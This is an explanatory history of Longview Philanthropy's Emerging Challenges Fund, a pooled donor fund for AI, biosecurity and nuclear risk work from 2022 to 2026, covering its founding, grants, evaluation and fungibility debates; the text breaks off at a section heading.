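# The Emerging Challenges Fund: Longview Philanthropy's pooled fund for smaller donors, 2022 to 2026

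## Who set up the fund, and why?

The Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations from the public to support work on the risks from advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. It opened in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund and closed to new donations in 2026. According to Longview Philanthropy's closure notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, it had more than 2,000 donors and made more than $3.5 million in grants.

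The Emerging Challenges Fund pooled donors' money and left professional grantmakers, who investigate charities and projects, to decide who received it. This arrangement appeals to donors who have no time to study biosecurity or AI policy. Grantmakers with a pool of money to spend can also ask an organisation how much it could actually use. However, donors have to trust the grantmakers, because they give before the grantmakers choose the recipients.

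The fund's grantmakers worked for Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018. Longview says it advises wealthy donors by introducing them to experts, briefing them on the risks it studies and recommending grants. Longview itself also had large backers. *Longview Philanthropy*, a community reference entry on the organisation, lists $15 million received by July 2022 from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on catastrophic risks.

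Longview's partner, Giving What We Can (GWWC), dealt mostly with people of more ordinary means. It began in 2009 and is best known for a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. More than 7,000 people in 94 countries had signed by March 2022, according to GWWC's *Announcing our 2022 strategy and how you can help (and we're hiring!)* (2022). GWWC also ran a website where people could donate to listed charities and funds.

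The fund's first name came from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Most longtermist donors fund work to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, because a large enough disaster could damage the long-term future or cut it off entirely. A donor can also want to prevent a pandemic without holding any view about the distant future.

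### Whose idea it was

Michael Townsend, Simran Dhaliwal and Kit Harris introduced the fund on 11 August 2022 as a joint project of GWWC and Longview. Their post, *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (2022), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Townsend was a researcher at GWWC, Dhaliwal was co-CEO of Longview, and Harris also worked at Longview.

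GWWC initiated the fund and asked Longview to manage the grantmaking, according to Townsend (2023) in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*. Townsend wrote that GWWC picked Longview for its reputation among people who promote effective giving and because its aims matched the fund that GWWC had in mind. The fund later belonged entirely to Longview, which wrote in its closing notice, "We launched the fund in August 2022", so readers could easily think that Longview had started it alone.

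Townsend made this statement while disclosing a conflict of interest. GWWC was assessing whether to recommend the fund to donors, and having created it was an embarrassment, so Townsend had little reason to exaggerate GWWC's part. (Townsend also disclosed that both organisations were then projects of one legal entity, Effective Ventures.) There is also evidence from before the launch. Giving What We Can's *Our strategy and plans*, with text dating from March 2022, lists the research team's plans for the year. One was to investigate whether to set up "a new longtermist fund" that would make "highly legible grants", and potentially to help direct it, though the item doesn't name a partner.

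Longview's sentence is still true, since Longview did launch the fund, with GWWC. Elsewhere on its website, Longview says it partnered with GWWC to create the fund, and the closing notice thanks GWWC for four years of partnership. EA Funds, which runs several public grantmaking funds, was also involved. One of its staff, posting as calebp, commented under the announcement that they had taken part in some of the strategic decisions that led to the launch.

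At the start, Longview did the research and chose the grants. GWWC took donations through its platform, wrote the launch announcement and later wrote the grant reports with Longview's help. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund December 2022 Grants Report* (2022) describes the same split, with GWWC handling communications and Longview handling research and grantmaking. Longview has since added that its recommendations came with input from GWWC's research team.

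As a result, the people who explained the fund to the public were mostly not the people who had evaluated the grants. Townsend answered most of the questions under the announcement and reminded readers there that grantmaking was primarily Longview's responsibility. This arrangement lasted until November 2023, when Longview took over communications and the fund got its second name.

### Something for new longtermists to do

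The timing of the fund's launch was connected to *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism written for general readers by William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of GWWC's founders. The book came out in the United States on 16 August, five days after the launch, and in Britain on 1 September. Giving What We Can's *August Newsletter 2022* (2022) announced the fund and the book in the same sentence and listed some of MacAskill's media coverage: interviews with *Time* and the *Guardian*, and long conversations on *The Ezra Klein Show* and *The Tim Ferriss Show*.

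Townsend and colleagues expected longtermism to become "significantly more mainstream" as a result, and they foresaw that readers persuaded by the book would need to know what to do next. The movement usually advised people to change careers, and the three thought this would remain the best option for many. For many others, and perhaps for most people, they judged that donating was the most straightforward way to contribute. Someone in their forties with a mortgage and no background in machine learning can easily set up a monthly donation, but they still need to decide where to send it.

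GWWC had already been making the case for this answer. In February 2022, *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* (Townsend, 2022) argued that small donors could still have a significant impact on the long-term future even though large funders were already active in the field. The defence of that claim continued under the launch announcement.

Besides raising money, Townsend and colleagues hoped that donors would go on to think and talk about future generations, and that the subject would come up more often in conversations with friends, in voting and in career choices. This matched Giving What We Can's general view of its work. In its strategy post that March, it had guessed that, from a longtermist point of view, its indirect effects, such as bringing people into effective altruism and keeping them there, probably outweighed the money it moved. The staff also valued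 giving as something almost anyone could do, because they worried about how the movement looked. They wrote that, from outside, it might seem focused on billionaires and on projects whose benefit to others was hard to see, and they cited community surveys in which elitism was among the main complaints.

If part of the fund's purpose was to involve people, it could have been worth running even where a larger funder would have paid for the same grant anyway, which its founders conceded would often happen. But nobody had a good way to check. GWWC said that its indirect effects were hard to measure, and a count of donors doesn't show whether any of them voted differently or changed jobs.

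The founders pointed to GiveWell, a charity evaluator known mainly for its global health recommendations, which was moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year from more than a hundred thousand people who had given through it over time. "In the best case", they wrote, the Longtermism Fund could follow a similar trajectory and become a significant part of longtermist funding. GiveWell had just reported raising a record $595 million in 2021. Longview granted about $3.5 million from the fund over four years, or about 0.6% of that amount.

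They called it the best case, but the comparison with GiveWell was weaker than it looked. GiveWell's supporters can read estimates of what it costs to save a life with bednets. No comparable estimates exist for reducing the chance of nuclear war. Townsend acknowledged in 2023 that experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a given grant does more good than harm, and that it is hard to find out which interventions had which effects. A public fund in this field therefore had to win trust by some means other than results.

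### The gap beside the Long-Term Future Fund

Longtermists with a few hundred dollars to give could already donate to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an older pooled fund run by EA Funds and open to the public. When the Emerging Challenges Fund launched, the LTFF was the most popular longtermist option among GWWC's members. The case for a second fund was based on what the LTFF paid for.

In September 2020, for example, the LTFF's managers gave $394,200 to 12 recipients, an average of about $33,000 (EA Funds, *September 2020*, 2020). Robert Miles received $60,000 to make videos about AI safety. Gavin Taylor received $30,000 for a computational study of whether tuned pulses of light could destroy viruses by making them vibrate, and Alexis Carlier received $5,000, mainly to survey researchers on how they thought AI might go wrong. The managers deliberately focused on small grants like these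 because individual donors cannot easily find and vet a lone researcher, and big foundations were less active in small grants.

Donors also needed to know a lot to judge its grants. The managers published several paragraphs on some grants, including their doubts. When they gave $75,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, the manager Oliver Habryka explained at length his scepticism of safety research that stays too close to mainstream machine learning, and said there was a roughly 20% chance that he would change his mind about similar grants in future. This is unusually candid for a funder, but a reader needs to know the field, and some of the people in it, to tell whether Habryka was right. Such disclosure differs from what GWWC came to call legibility, which requires a case for the grant that a wide range of donors can follow.

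Some LTFF donors had asked for that. When EA Funds surveyed the fund's donors in 2020, their average likelihood of recommending it to a friend or colleague was 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. The score is weak evidence of discontent, since some satisfied donors gave low scores because their friends had no interest in longtermism. The comments are stronger evidence, as some donors were surprised at how many of the grants concerned AI, and some said they would prefer grants to established, reputable institutions. EA Funds replied that it would consider a separate option for them, possibly a fund that mainly supported organisations that Open Philanthropy already funded.

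The following spring, Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere (2021) wrote in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* that EA Funds was still considering one or more new funds, "primarily a legible longtermist fund". They also reported record numbers of applications in November 2020 and again in March 2021, more than the existing managers could handle, and they had put off most of the discussion about which funds should exist. EA Funds never opened the new fund. Townsend later gave its working title as the "Legible Longtermism Fund" and understood that EA Funds had liked the idea but lacked the capacity, which fits the workload Vollmer and Deere had reported.

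In May 2022, Giving What We Can (GWWC) announced a restructuring that had begun in late 2021, in which EA Funds moved to concentrate on grantmaking and GWWC took over the donation platform (Giving What We Can, 2022). GWWC now had the website and the relationship with donors but no grantmaking team, which probably explains why it turned to Longview for one. It is unclear whether GWWC adopted the EA Funds idea directly or arrived at a similar one independently, though both sets of plans use the word "legible".

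Townsend and colleagues took care not to disparage the LTFF in the launch announcement. They called it an excellent choice for donors "with a lot of context" and said its managers had intentionally not made accessibility a central concern. They expected newer donors to prefer supporting larger organisations whose work was easier to explain. Their examples of likely recipients were the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies how to prevent and respond to pandemics; the Council on Strategic Risks, which works on nuclear policy among other things; the Centre for the Governance of AI; and CHAI. CHAI had also been an LTFF grantee two years before. The difference between the two funds was therefore one of emphasis, and GWWC continued to take donations for both.

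The large funders seem to have had no objection. A commenter asked whether people at the LTFF or Open Philanthropy agreed with the plan, and Townsend replied on 12 August that GWWC had approached Open Philanthropy staff about setting up the fund and had "received positive feedback". Townsend added that a reviewer there also expected some organisations to prefer money from a fund with many small donors. Townsend was one of the fund's founders, and this brief summary named no one and mentioned no reservations. Open Philanthropy also had little reason to discourage the plan, because if small donors took on part of the cost of organisations it already supported, it would have more left to spend on others.

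## How did a donation become a grant?

People gave to the fund through Giving What We Can's website, and their money did not go straight to Longview Philanthropy. On an older version of its fund page, which a grants-listing site copied, Longview told donors that gifts made through the website "are donations to Giving What We Can". According to Giving What We Can's more exact account, each gift went to one of its funding partners, which are registered charities that use its name and run its activities in their own countries. This let donors in different countries support the same fund in their own currency and, where possible, with tax relief.

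The funding partner then legally controlled the money. Partners must by law make the final decision on where it goes, so a donor's choice of the Emerging Challenges Fund was a strong request. GWWC says partners rarely depart from such requests. They might do so if, for example, a programme closes or sanctions block a payment.

The legal chain was shorter in the fund's first year because GWWC and Longview both still belonged to Effective Ventures. Longview now has two legal entities of its own, a British non-profit company and an American charity, according to its *Contact* page.

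It is less clear who made the final payment to a grantee. GWWC says its funding partners make grants from the pools they hold, on the advice of grantmakers. According to Longview's *Grantmaking* page, Longview itself makes transfers from the ECF. Both accounts can be right if the partners passed money to Longview before it paid the grantees. Neither organisation kept any of the donations, since GWWC charges no platform fees and other donors pay Longview's running costs.

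### Who could give

Longview offered the fund to "anyone" (Longview Philanthropy, 2025, *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*), but GWWC's platform had a $5 minimum gift. Habeeb, a student in Nigeria, wrote about running into this limit in *Reflections on the $5 Minimum Donation Barrier*. Some students there live on $20 to $50 a month, so $5 can cover a week's meals or transport. GWWC's head of marketing guessed that processing fees made smaller gifts impractical, and suggested that Habeeb's friends pool their money until they had $5. Habeeb was writing about the platform in general, but the limit presumably applied to the ECF too.

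In 2025 Longview Philanthropy began advising people who wanted to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, and it offered them a private Frontier AI Fund. It directed "other donors" to the ECF. The Frontier AI Fund had opened in late 2024 and had already raised $8.6 million, more than twice what the ECF granted in four years.

Longview reported on the private funds only to their donors, so it could use them for confidential or riskier projects, but it had to explain ECF grants in public.

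### How Longview chose

Organisations could not apply for money when the fund opened. Asked about this in the comments on the launch announcement by Townsend and colleagues, Townsend said they planned to review the policy within the first year. Longview's staff chose the fund's grants from projects they found through their existing search for projects to recommend to wealthy donors. *Longtermism Fund* (2022), Giving What We Can's report on the first round, put this general work at thousands of hours a year. By late 2025 Longview was also saying that its grantmakers could launch requests for proposals backed by a pooled fund.

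Longview Philanthropy starts with a longlist of projects that its researchers and outside experts consider promising. For the best of these, it asks what the largest effects of a grant would be, what would happen without the grant, how competent the key people are, why the project might fail and what harm it could do. In a second stage, the investigators settle the open questions and the budget, and write down concrete predictions about the results. Longview recommends the grant if at least two members of its team consider it exceptional.

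As Townsend described it in 2023, Longview's staff ranked the available grants roughly against each other, not against a fixed standard. They funded those at the top unless it seemed better to save the money or pass the opportunity to another funder. Townsend checked one ECF grant in some depth. Another funder had referred it, and Longview had consulted two independent experts, taken references on the people involved and made funding conditional on how the first year went. Other investigations were less thorough, and in at least one, Longview had barely discussed how large the grant should be.

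The outside experts mattered because the fund's named managers knew some of its subjects better than others. In August 2022 a commenter, NunoSempere, observed that none of the managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity. Townsend answered that grants in those areas would draw heavily on people with that expertise, and on the work of Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund collapsed along with FTX that November, before Longview had announced any grants from the Longtermism Fund.

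A project that met Longview's usual criteria also had to suit this fund. At launch, Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can set two tests for this, legibility and whether the organisation might benefit from having many funders instead of one. They thought, for example, that a group promoting longtermist ideas to the public might be more effective if many people funded it.

The two tests were originally joined by "and/or", so a project needed to pass only one. Longview later required every grantee to have a legible case, and said in 2025 that grantees "often, though not always" passed the other test, which was whether a project would benefit from having many donors. That test seems to have counted for little in the early rounds. Longview's reasons for the first nine grants covered track records, plans and funding needs, but did not mention this benefit.

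### The first round

GWWC announced the first four grants on 20 December 2022, four months after the launch. By then 295 donors had given just over $175,000, a mean of about $590 each. A few large gifts could have raised the mean well above what most people gave.

The four grants totalled exactly $175,000 because Longview had based the amounts on what the fund had received by that day. CHAI received $70,000 for graduate students, affiliated researchers and the infrastructure they needed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation led by the MIT scientist Kevin Esvelt, received $60,000 for research scientists, a trial of air sanitisation and a new policy unit. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, received $30,000 for a team that studied, among other things, whether longtermists should invest in new causes. The Council on Strategic Risks received the remaining $15,000, or about 25 average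 gifts, for nuclear policy work and fellowships. CHAI and the Council were both on the founders' August list of likely recipients.

These grants covered the three causes the fund supported throughout its life. Longview worried that AI systems could enable serious cyberattacks or escape human control. In biosecurity, its main concern was that advances in synthetic biology would let malicious people create a pandemic cheaply. Its nuclear grants focused on wars involving the United States, Russia and China. The Rethink Priorities grant fell outside these three causes, and Giving What We Can listed it under a fourth, promoting and improving longtermist ideas.

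Longview divided the $175,000 among causes instead of giving it all to whichever it thought best. GWWC explained that even expert grantmakers were very unsure which risk the next dollar would reduce most. The fund also wanted its first grants to represent how it might divide money in future, and GWWC saw a benefit in showing donors a range of approaches. This last reason has more to do with introducing people to the field than with getting the most from each dollar. GWWC acknowledged this tension and said that cost-effectiveness would probably outweigh variety if one cause proved persistently and notably better.

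### The grants from 2023 to 2025

The table shows the later grants, taken from the list Longview Philanthropy published with its 2024 report and from its descriptions of the 2025 grants. An asterisk marks a project that also received money from Longview's partners or its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. The bottom row of grants lists those that Longview's short summaries do not link to a single cause.

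| Cause | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (types of work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | METR, $220,000*; Harvard University, $110,000*; FAR.AI, $100,000 | Six EU civil society organisations, $733,000 | AI governance in the US and Europe; tests of AI capabilities; effects of AI on society |
| Biosecurity | Nuclear Threat Initiative, $100,000; Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, $80,000; Blueprint Biosecurity, $50,000* | None | Research on whether AI could speed up biological misuse |
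| Nuclear weapons | Carnegie Endowment, $52,000*; Brown University and Oregon Research Institute, $20,000* | Council on Strategic Risks, $210,000 | None |
| More than one, or unspecified | None | Horizon Institute, $150,000; Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $150,000; Pacific Forum, $50,000* | US–China discussions on AI and arms control |
| Total | $732,000 | $1,293,000 | Six grants |

For METR, Harvard and the Carnegie Endowment, the amounts in the table match the fund's own grants as GWWC reported them in August 2023, so the partners' money was in addition to these amounts. The Pacific Forum figure, for unofficial talks between the United States and China, is harder to interpret because Longview said only that the ECF and its partners had funded the project jointly.

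Many of the 2023 grants paid for ordinary needs. Harvard's grant was mainly for a computing cluster and graduate students to study how AI systems work internally. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether new AI models have dangerous capabilities, and it spent its grant mostly on staff. The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics put $80,000 towards the salary of a Director of Research and Administration, because its government and foundation money could generally be spent only on direct research.

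AI received 40% of the money in the first round, 59% in 2023 and at least 57% in 2024, when no grant went to biosecurity alone. Most of the work that Longview described for 2025 also concerned AI. Longview may have decided that AI was now the better use of money, as GWWC had said it might, or the shift may reflect its staffing. At the end of 2025, Longview reported having six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones, and mentioned none for biosecurity.

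### Six groups in Brussels

Longview applied both tests most clearly in 2024, when it gave $733,000 to six civil society organisations. The European Union had passed its AI Act and was drafting a Code of Practice, which sets out how companies that build general-purpose AI models can comply with the Act. The six groups had been invited to help write the Code.

There was a clear case for funding the groups, which could offer expertise to officials working out how to apply a new law to a difficult technology. The groups also had good reason to want many funders, because a group that advises on rules for AI companies loses credibility if its money comes from one interest group. That reason applies much less to a computing cluster at Harvard. Longview said the fund had let it pay quickly while the need was urgent, and that it hoped these grants would "exemplify" how the ECF worked.

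A sceptic could reply that Longview, not the 2,000 donors, chose these groups, and that it also advised the large donors from whom the groups were supposed to look independent. Still, a group that receives money from a public fund can truthfully say that no single donor paid for its work, which may satisfy a journalist or official who asks.

### Four rounds a year, or two

The founders had promised grants "approximately once each quarter". Two days after the launch, Townsend said that payments would "likely" come twice a year, and in December 2022 Giving What We Can (GWWC) planned a report roughly every six months. The second report took eight months. In *Longtermism Fund* (2023), published in August 2023, GWWC apologised for being two months late and partly blamed delays in paying out the grants.

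The first round had been slow as well. Giving What We Can (GWWC) had announced that grantees would have their money in January 2023, and later said it should not have made that announcement. Staff still had to check each organisation and sign a grant agreement, and some grantees wanted to check the funder too. For the second round, GWWC waited until all five grantees had passed these checks before publishing.

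A third report followed in December 2023. The three 2023 grants not in the August report total $170,000 and probably came from this round. A quarterly schedule would have produced about five rounds by then. Someone who gave in January 2023 waited seven months to learn where the money might go, a long time for a fund meant to attract newcomers.

In early 2024 the fund's managers told GWWC that they typically made grants twice a year. Longview then published annual reports for 2024 and 2025. But it had money ready when the EU groups needed it, and in 2025 it said its grantmakers could act on urgent opportunities within days.

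### How much came in, and from whom

By August 2023, 598 donors had given more than $750,000, and Longview had recommended $737,000 in grants, so the fund was spending nearly everything it received. The average amount given per donor had roughly doubled since December, to about $1,250.

Longview reported "$1.5M contributed by 2,171 donors in 2025", but the number of donors looks like a running total. Longview's closing notice gives "more than 2,000" for the fund's whole life, which would be oddly low if 2,171 people had given in 2025 alone. The $1.5 million probably does cover only 2025. Grants to the end of 2024 came to $2.2 million, and Longview put the total at more than $3.5 million when it closed the fund, which leaves at least $1.3 million for 2025 and 2026. Dividing $1.5 million by 2,171 is therefore a poor guide to the average gift.

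Some of this money came from people who had never picked the ECF. In November 2023 GWWC created the Risks and Resilience Fund for donors who wanted a single default for catastrophic risks. GWWC planned to split the money equally between the ECF and the Long-Term Future Fund. A gift could now pass through two funds before becoming a grant, with GWWC's researchers choosing the second fund and Longview choosing the ECF's grants.

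Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page lists the transfers with their dates. In 2024 the ECF received about $149,000 and £43,000 this way, or roughly $200,000. From January to October 2025 it received $421,935, £105,436 and €32,495, or about $600,000 at the year's exchange rates. More than half of that arrived in one transfer in July. If Longview counted these transfers in its $1.5 million, around 40% of the fund's income that year depended on GWWC continuing to recommend it.

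The transfers continued in 2026, with $128,295, £54,336 and €28,593 by June. Longview said the ECF's last round would include donations already in progress if GWWC received them by 30 September. Gifts to the Risks and Resilience Fund before October would support both that round and the final grants of the Long-Term Future Fund, which was also closing.

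## Did small gifts change what was funded?

Suppose a biosecurity charity needs $500,000 for next year and a large foundation is ready to pay all of it. The Longtermism Fund then gives the charity $50,000, so the foundation cuts its own grant to $450,000. The charity still has $500,000, and the foundation has $50,000 left for something else. The fund's donors have in effect paid for whatever the foundation does with that $50,000, though they think they paid for biosecurity.

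This is called fungibility, and it can be partial. If the foundation cuts its grant by only $20,000, the charity ends up with $530,000, so the donors have added $30,000 to its budget and freed $20,000 for the foundation to spend elsewhere. If no large funder wants to support the charity, the donors' whole $50,000 adds to its budget.

A donor to a fungible project therefore needs to judge the foundation as well as the charity. Little is lost if the foundation spends the $50,000 on something the donor would gladly have supported, but if it spends the money on something the donor thinks useless, the donor has in effect paid for that. A commenter on Giving What We Can's forum post about its 2023 evaluations raised this worry about The Humane League, an animal charity that Open Philanthropy also supported. Only about 10% of Open Philanthropy's grant money had gone to animal welfare, so a gift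 to the League might mostly free up money for helping people. After hearing from the head of Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, the commenter said they thought donors needn't worry much about this.

Some of the money freed by the Longtermism Fund's grants belonged to donors whom Longview advised. If the fund paid for a project, Longview could recommend a different one to a wealthy client.

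### The founders' replies

Townsend and colleagues raised the problem themselves in the launch announcement, and they gave several reasons for not being very troubled by it.

They said it was good to free up money for other funders in the field, and warned that donors who disagreed with Open Philanthropy or with Longview's other work might not want to give. This is a sound reply for someone who shares those funders' values, but a newcomer would find it hard to tell whether they do. On its page about Longview's fund, GWWC later suggested that donors check by looking through Open Philanthropy's grants, and noted that many of Longview's own recommendations were not public. If a donation frees up other funders' money, the fund's list of grantees is also a poor guide to what the donation achieved, since the real effect may have been on a grant the donor never heard about.

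The founders also thought that fungibility might decline if the fund grew, because it could then build the capacity to do its own grantmaking and find projects that nobody else would have paid for. This didn't happen. In 2025 the fund reported $1.5 million in contributions, while Longview Philanthropy directed more than $50 million overall. The fund was never big enough to justify a separate research team, and Longview Philanthropy eventually closed it, partly because running it well took sustained attention.

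Townsend and colleagues' argument about grantees' preferences holds up better. They expected many organisations to prefer a large pool of individual donors to a single foundation, and they wanted small donors to support those organisations while foundations concentrated on more obscure work. If an organisation needs to show that it is independent, $50,000 from the public can be worth more to it than $50,000 from a foundation, even if its total budget stays the same. The six groups advising on the EU's AI rules needed to show this, and they received 57% of the fund's money in 2024. But the size of the public's share matters. The charity in the example still gets 90% of its budget from one foundation, and few critics would call it independent. Several of the fund's other grantees also took money from Longview's partners for the same projects.

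### Was good work going unfunded?

Finally, the founders argued that many valuable projects had no funder, so any increase in total funding would pay for some of them. They cited the FTX Future Fund, which had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round.

That figure overstates the shortage. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had received over 1,700 applications and funded 69, but proposals within its top priorities did much better than 4%. First reviewers thought that only 20% of the applications deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund supported 18% of those. This leaves roughly 280 projects that looked promising at first and got nothing, far fewer than the 1,600 or so that a 4% success rate would imply. A lack of money probably didn't hold most of them back. By then the Future Fund had committed about $132 million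 in four months, and its staff complained that the open call took too much of their time and produced fewer new founders than they had hoped.

Acceptance rates also depend heavily on who applies. The LTFF funded 37.4% of its applications between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023), but that doesn't mean good projects were nine times easier to fund there.

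FTX's unexpected collapse in November 2022 made the argument stronger. The Future Fund's staff resigned in an open letter, which Fortune (2022) reprinted in part, saying it looked as if the fund could not honour many of the grants it had committed to. The 4% no longer described any working funder, but there was now much less money for the same projects. SecureBio had been among the largest winners of the open call, with $1.2 million to hire staff. In December the Longtermism Fund awarded it $60,000. It is unclear how much of the Future Fund's money SecureBio received, but a gift to the field that winter was less likely to displace another donor's than a gift made in August.

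The clearest claims that the fund changed what happened come from its second round, in August 2023. Giving What We Can said that the $100,000 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was restricted to a bioweapons project that was unlikely to go ahead without it. The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics had reported that its $80,000 funding gap could be hard to fill otherwise. These two grants made up about a third of the round. METR received the largest grant, $220,000. It still needed millions of dollars over the next 18 months, so it could have used the fund's money even if others also gave.

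These claims come from the funder and its grantees, and nobody seems to have checked them afterwards. The restriction on the NTI grant is also weaker protection than it sounds, because an organisation with ample reserves can choose to pay for a project itself. SoGive, a charity research group, had recently written about NTI's financial reserves. GWWC replied in a footnote that this was not directly relevant, because the project probably wouldn't happen without the grant. A donor might reasonably have asked why NTI would not pay for the project itself.

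### Would a legible fund miss the best projects?

In a comment on the fund's announcement, Nuño Sempere asked whether the best opportunities would meet the fund's standard for legibility, and suspected that they might not. For example, a grant to a brilliant but unknown researcher with a strange idea may be excellent but hard to explain to a large group of donors.

Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager who posts as Linch, answered that the drawback was smaller than it looked, because skilled grantmakers would recognise a great project that was hard to explain and could forward it to another funder. Sempere called this a good point. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds, who said he was probably biased, added that excellent but hard-to-explain projects already had good options in the LTFF and in FTX's regranting programme, which gave more than 100 people budgets to make their own grants.

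Townsend partly agreed with Sempere, saying that some of the LTFF's small grants might well do more good per dollar than a typical grant from the new fund, though this was hard to tell before the new fund had made any grants. But Townsend had looked through the grants databases of Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, and thought a significant share of their money went to work that would be legible enough, so the new fund would have plenty to support.

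Zhang's reply works only if the referrals happen, and there is little public evidence on how often they did. Parikh's reply lost half its force within three months, when the regranting programme disappeared along with FTX. Townsend's search of the databases showed that legible work was common, but it found that work among projects that large funders already supported, where a small donor's gift is most likely to be fungible. Grants that are easier to explain to the public are usually also easier for a foundation to approve, so the fund's two main weaknesses were connected.

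### GWWC examines Longview

In November 2023 GWWC published evaluations of several organisations, including Longview, that recommend charities or make grants. GWWC needed to decide which funds to recommend and which should receive money from its new Risks and Resilience Fund. In a survey of 16 fundraising organisations, six had named Longview as an evaluator they might start to rely on if GWWC reviewed it favourably.

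Giving What We Can spent only about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, and its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* notes that planning and discussion took up much of that time. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that month, Hoeijmakers, HF and Townsend (2023) said that only two people worked directly on deciding the recommendations. Neither had deep expertise in catastrophic risks.

They also saw only part of the evidence. According to Townsend, Longview gave them almost full access to the reasoning behind several of the fund's grants. For the others, they saw what Longview had told donors, which generally covered fewer considerations than its staff had discussed. They also read files on six grants or investigations from Longview's wider work, some with sensitive details removed.

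Townsend described two grants without naming them. One came from the Emerging Challenges Fund, the well-researched grant on which Longview had consulted two independent experts. Townsend looked for gaps and bad inferences in the reasoning and found no significant ones. But the subject was technical, and GWWC had to take most of the key premises on trust from Longview and its advisers. Townsend was impressed by how well Longview's staff handled the technical details, but was not an expert. Nobody else outside Longview got much further with Sempere's question about expertise.

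The other grant was several years old and came from outside the fund. Townsend knew the grantee, so could judge more independently. Several funders had wanted to support it, which creates a risk that each holds back in the hope that another will pay. Longview had used a calculation meant to avoid this when deciding how much to recommend, but it was blacked out in the file Townsend saw. Longview had also made forecasts about the grantee. Townsend checked them against public information and found that the grantee had done as well as predicted or better. The file contained nothing negative about the people involved, which Townsend thought a little one-sided.

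Townsend was very positive overall about Longview's process, including its network, its use of advisers, and its habit of writing down the case against a grant and explaining why the case for it was stronger. Townsend was also confident that Longview talked to other funders about who should pay for what, but had not checked detailed examples. If many of the fund's grants were fungible, their value depended on this coordination, which was one of the things GWWC had verified least.

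One criticism was that Longview's investigations varied in depth, although the longer ones tended to be for larger grants. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when considering a renewal. Townsend also raised the fact that Longview, unlike the LTFF and several other evaluators, had no fixed bar for grants. He accepted Longview's argument that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and that maintaining a formal bar would take time away from finding and assessing projects.

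The most serious criticism for donors was that the public reports left out how a grant might fail or do harm, which Longview nearly always discussed in its internal files. The fund had promised a transparent case for each grant but gave donors only the case in favour. Townsend blamed GWWC for most of the omission, since GWWC had written the reports.

### Compared with the Long-Term Future Fund

GWWC evaluated the LTFF in the same round. The table gives the main differences as Townsend saw them in late 2023.

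| | Emerging Challenges Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Typical recipients | Larger organisations | Individuals and newer, smaller projects |
| Number and size of grants | Few and large | Many and small |
| Grants related to AI risk | Fewer | More |
| Chance that another funder would have paid | Higher | Lower |
| Public explanations | More detailed, but one-sided | Less detailed, but more even-handed |
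| Grantmaking process | Less room for improvement | More room for improvement |

The LTFF paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each, while the Emerging Challenges Fund's first nine grants averaged about $82,000. The LTFF had grown faster than its staff could manage. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair. GWWC thought the LTFF needed to answer applicants faster and record its reasoning better, and blamed most of these problems on the growth in applications.

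A donor who mainly wants to fund something that would not otherwise happen has a fairly clear reason here to choose the LTFF. Townsend did not think this settled the matter, because displacing a good funder's money can do just as much good. Townsend also did not think that Longview's better process meant better grants, but by then no longer held the view, expressed under the launch announcement, that some of the LTFF's small grants might be more cost-effective.

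GWWC found no clear reason to give an extra dollar to one fund over the other, so it recommended both. The Risks and Resilience Fund is split equally between them because GWWC could measure so little, not because it found them equally good. GWWC had not yet examined a third option, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund run by the charity adviser Founders Pledge.

### How much weight the evaluation can bear

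GWWC had started the fund it was evaluating, and partway through the evaluation it gave up responsibility for the fund's communications to reduce this conflict of interest. According to Longview Philanthropy, GWWC's researchers had given input on grants, but Townsend did not list this among the conflicts.

The conflict affected the reasoning as well as the motives. One of GWWC's four reasons for recommending the fund was that its scope suited the Risks and Resilience Fund. GWWC had helped to design both, so they were likely to match. Townsend acknowledged the overlap but still counted it in the fund's favour.

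Still, the evaluation has some value as evidence. Townsend published criticisms that embarrassed GWWC, and those are its most believable findings. Two of the three outside reviewers who commented on a draft worked at Founders Pledge, which ran a competing fund. In the same round, GWWC declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations, so it was willing to disappoint an organisation it knew well, though it had not created that organisation. The evaluation's account of how Longview worked is probably reliable. Its conclusion that the grants were "plausibly highly cost-effective" is weaker, because it was based on a few files that Longview had supplied, and the two researchers had to defer to Longview on technical questions.

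The evaluation also became outdated. GWWC's page for the fund still cited it in February 2026, but the fund gave out about four-fifths of its grant money, including the grants to the six EU groups, after the August 2023 round.

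## How was the fund presented to donors, and why did it close?

In August 2022 Townsend and colleagues listed three main reasons to give to the Longtermism Fund. Donors could help prevent catastrophes, "thereby safeguarding the long-term future of humanity". Experts would choose the grants, and donors would be giving as part of a community. Some of the money would also go to work that promoted longtermist ideas.

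The three wrote mainly for people who already found longtermism appealing. Their legibility test required a case that "most donors interested in longtermism will understand". Over the next three years, Longview kept the experts, the three risks and the many donors in its appeals but removed the philosophy.

### The handover and the new name

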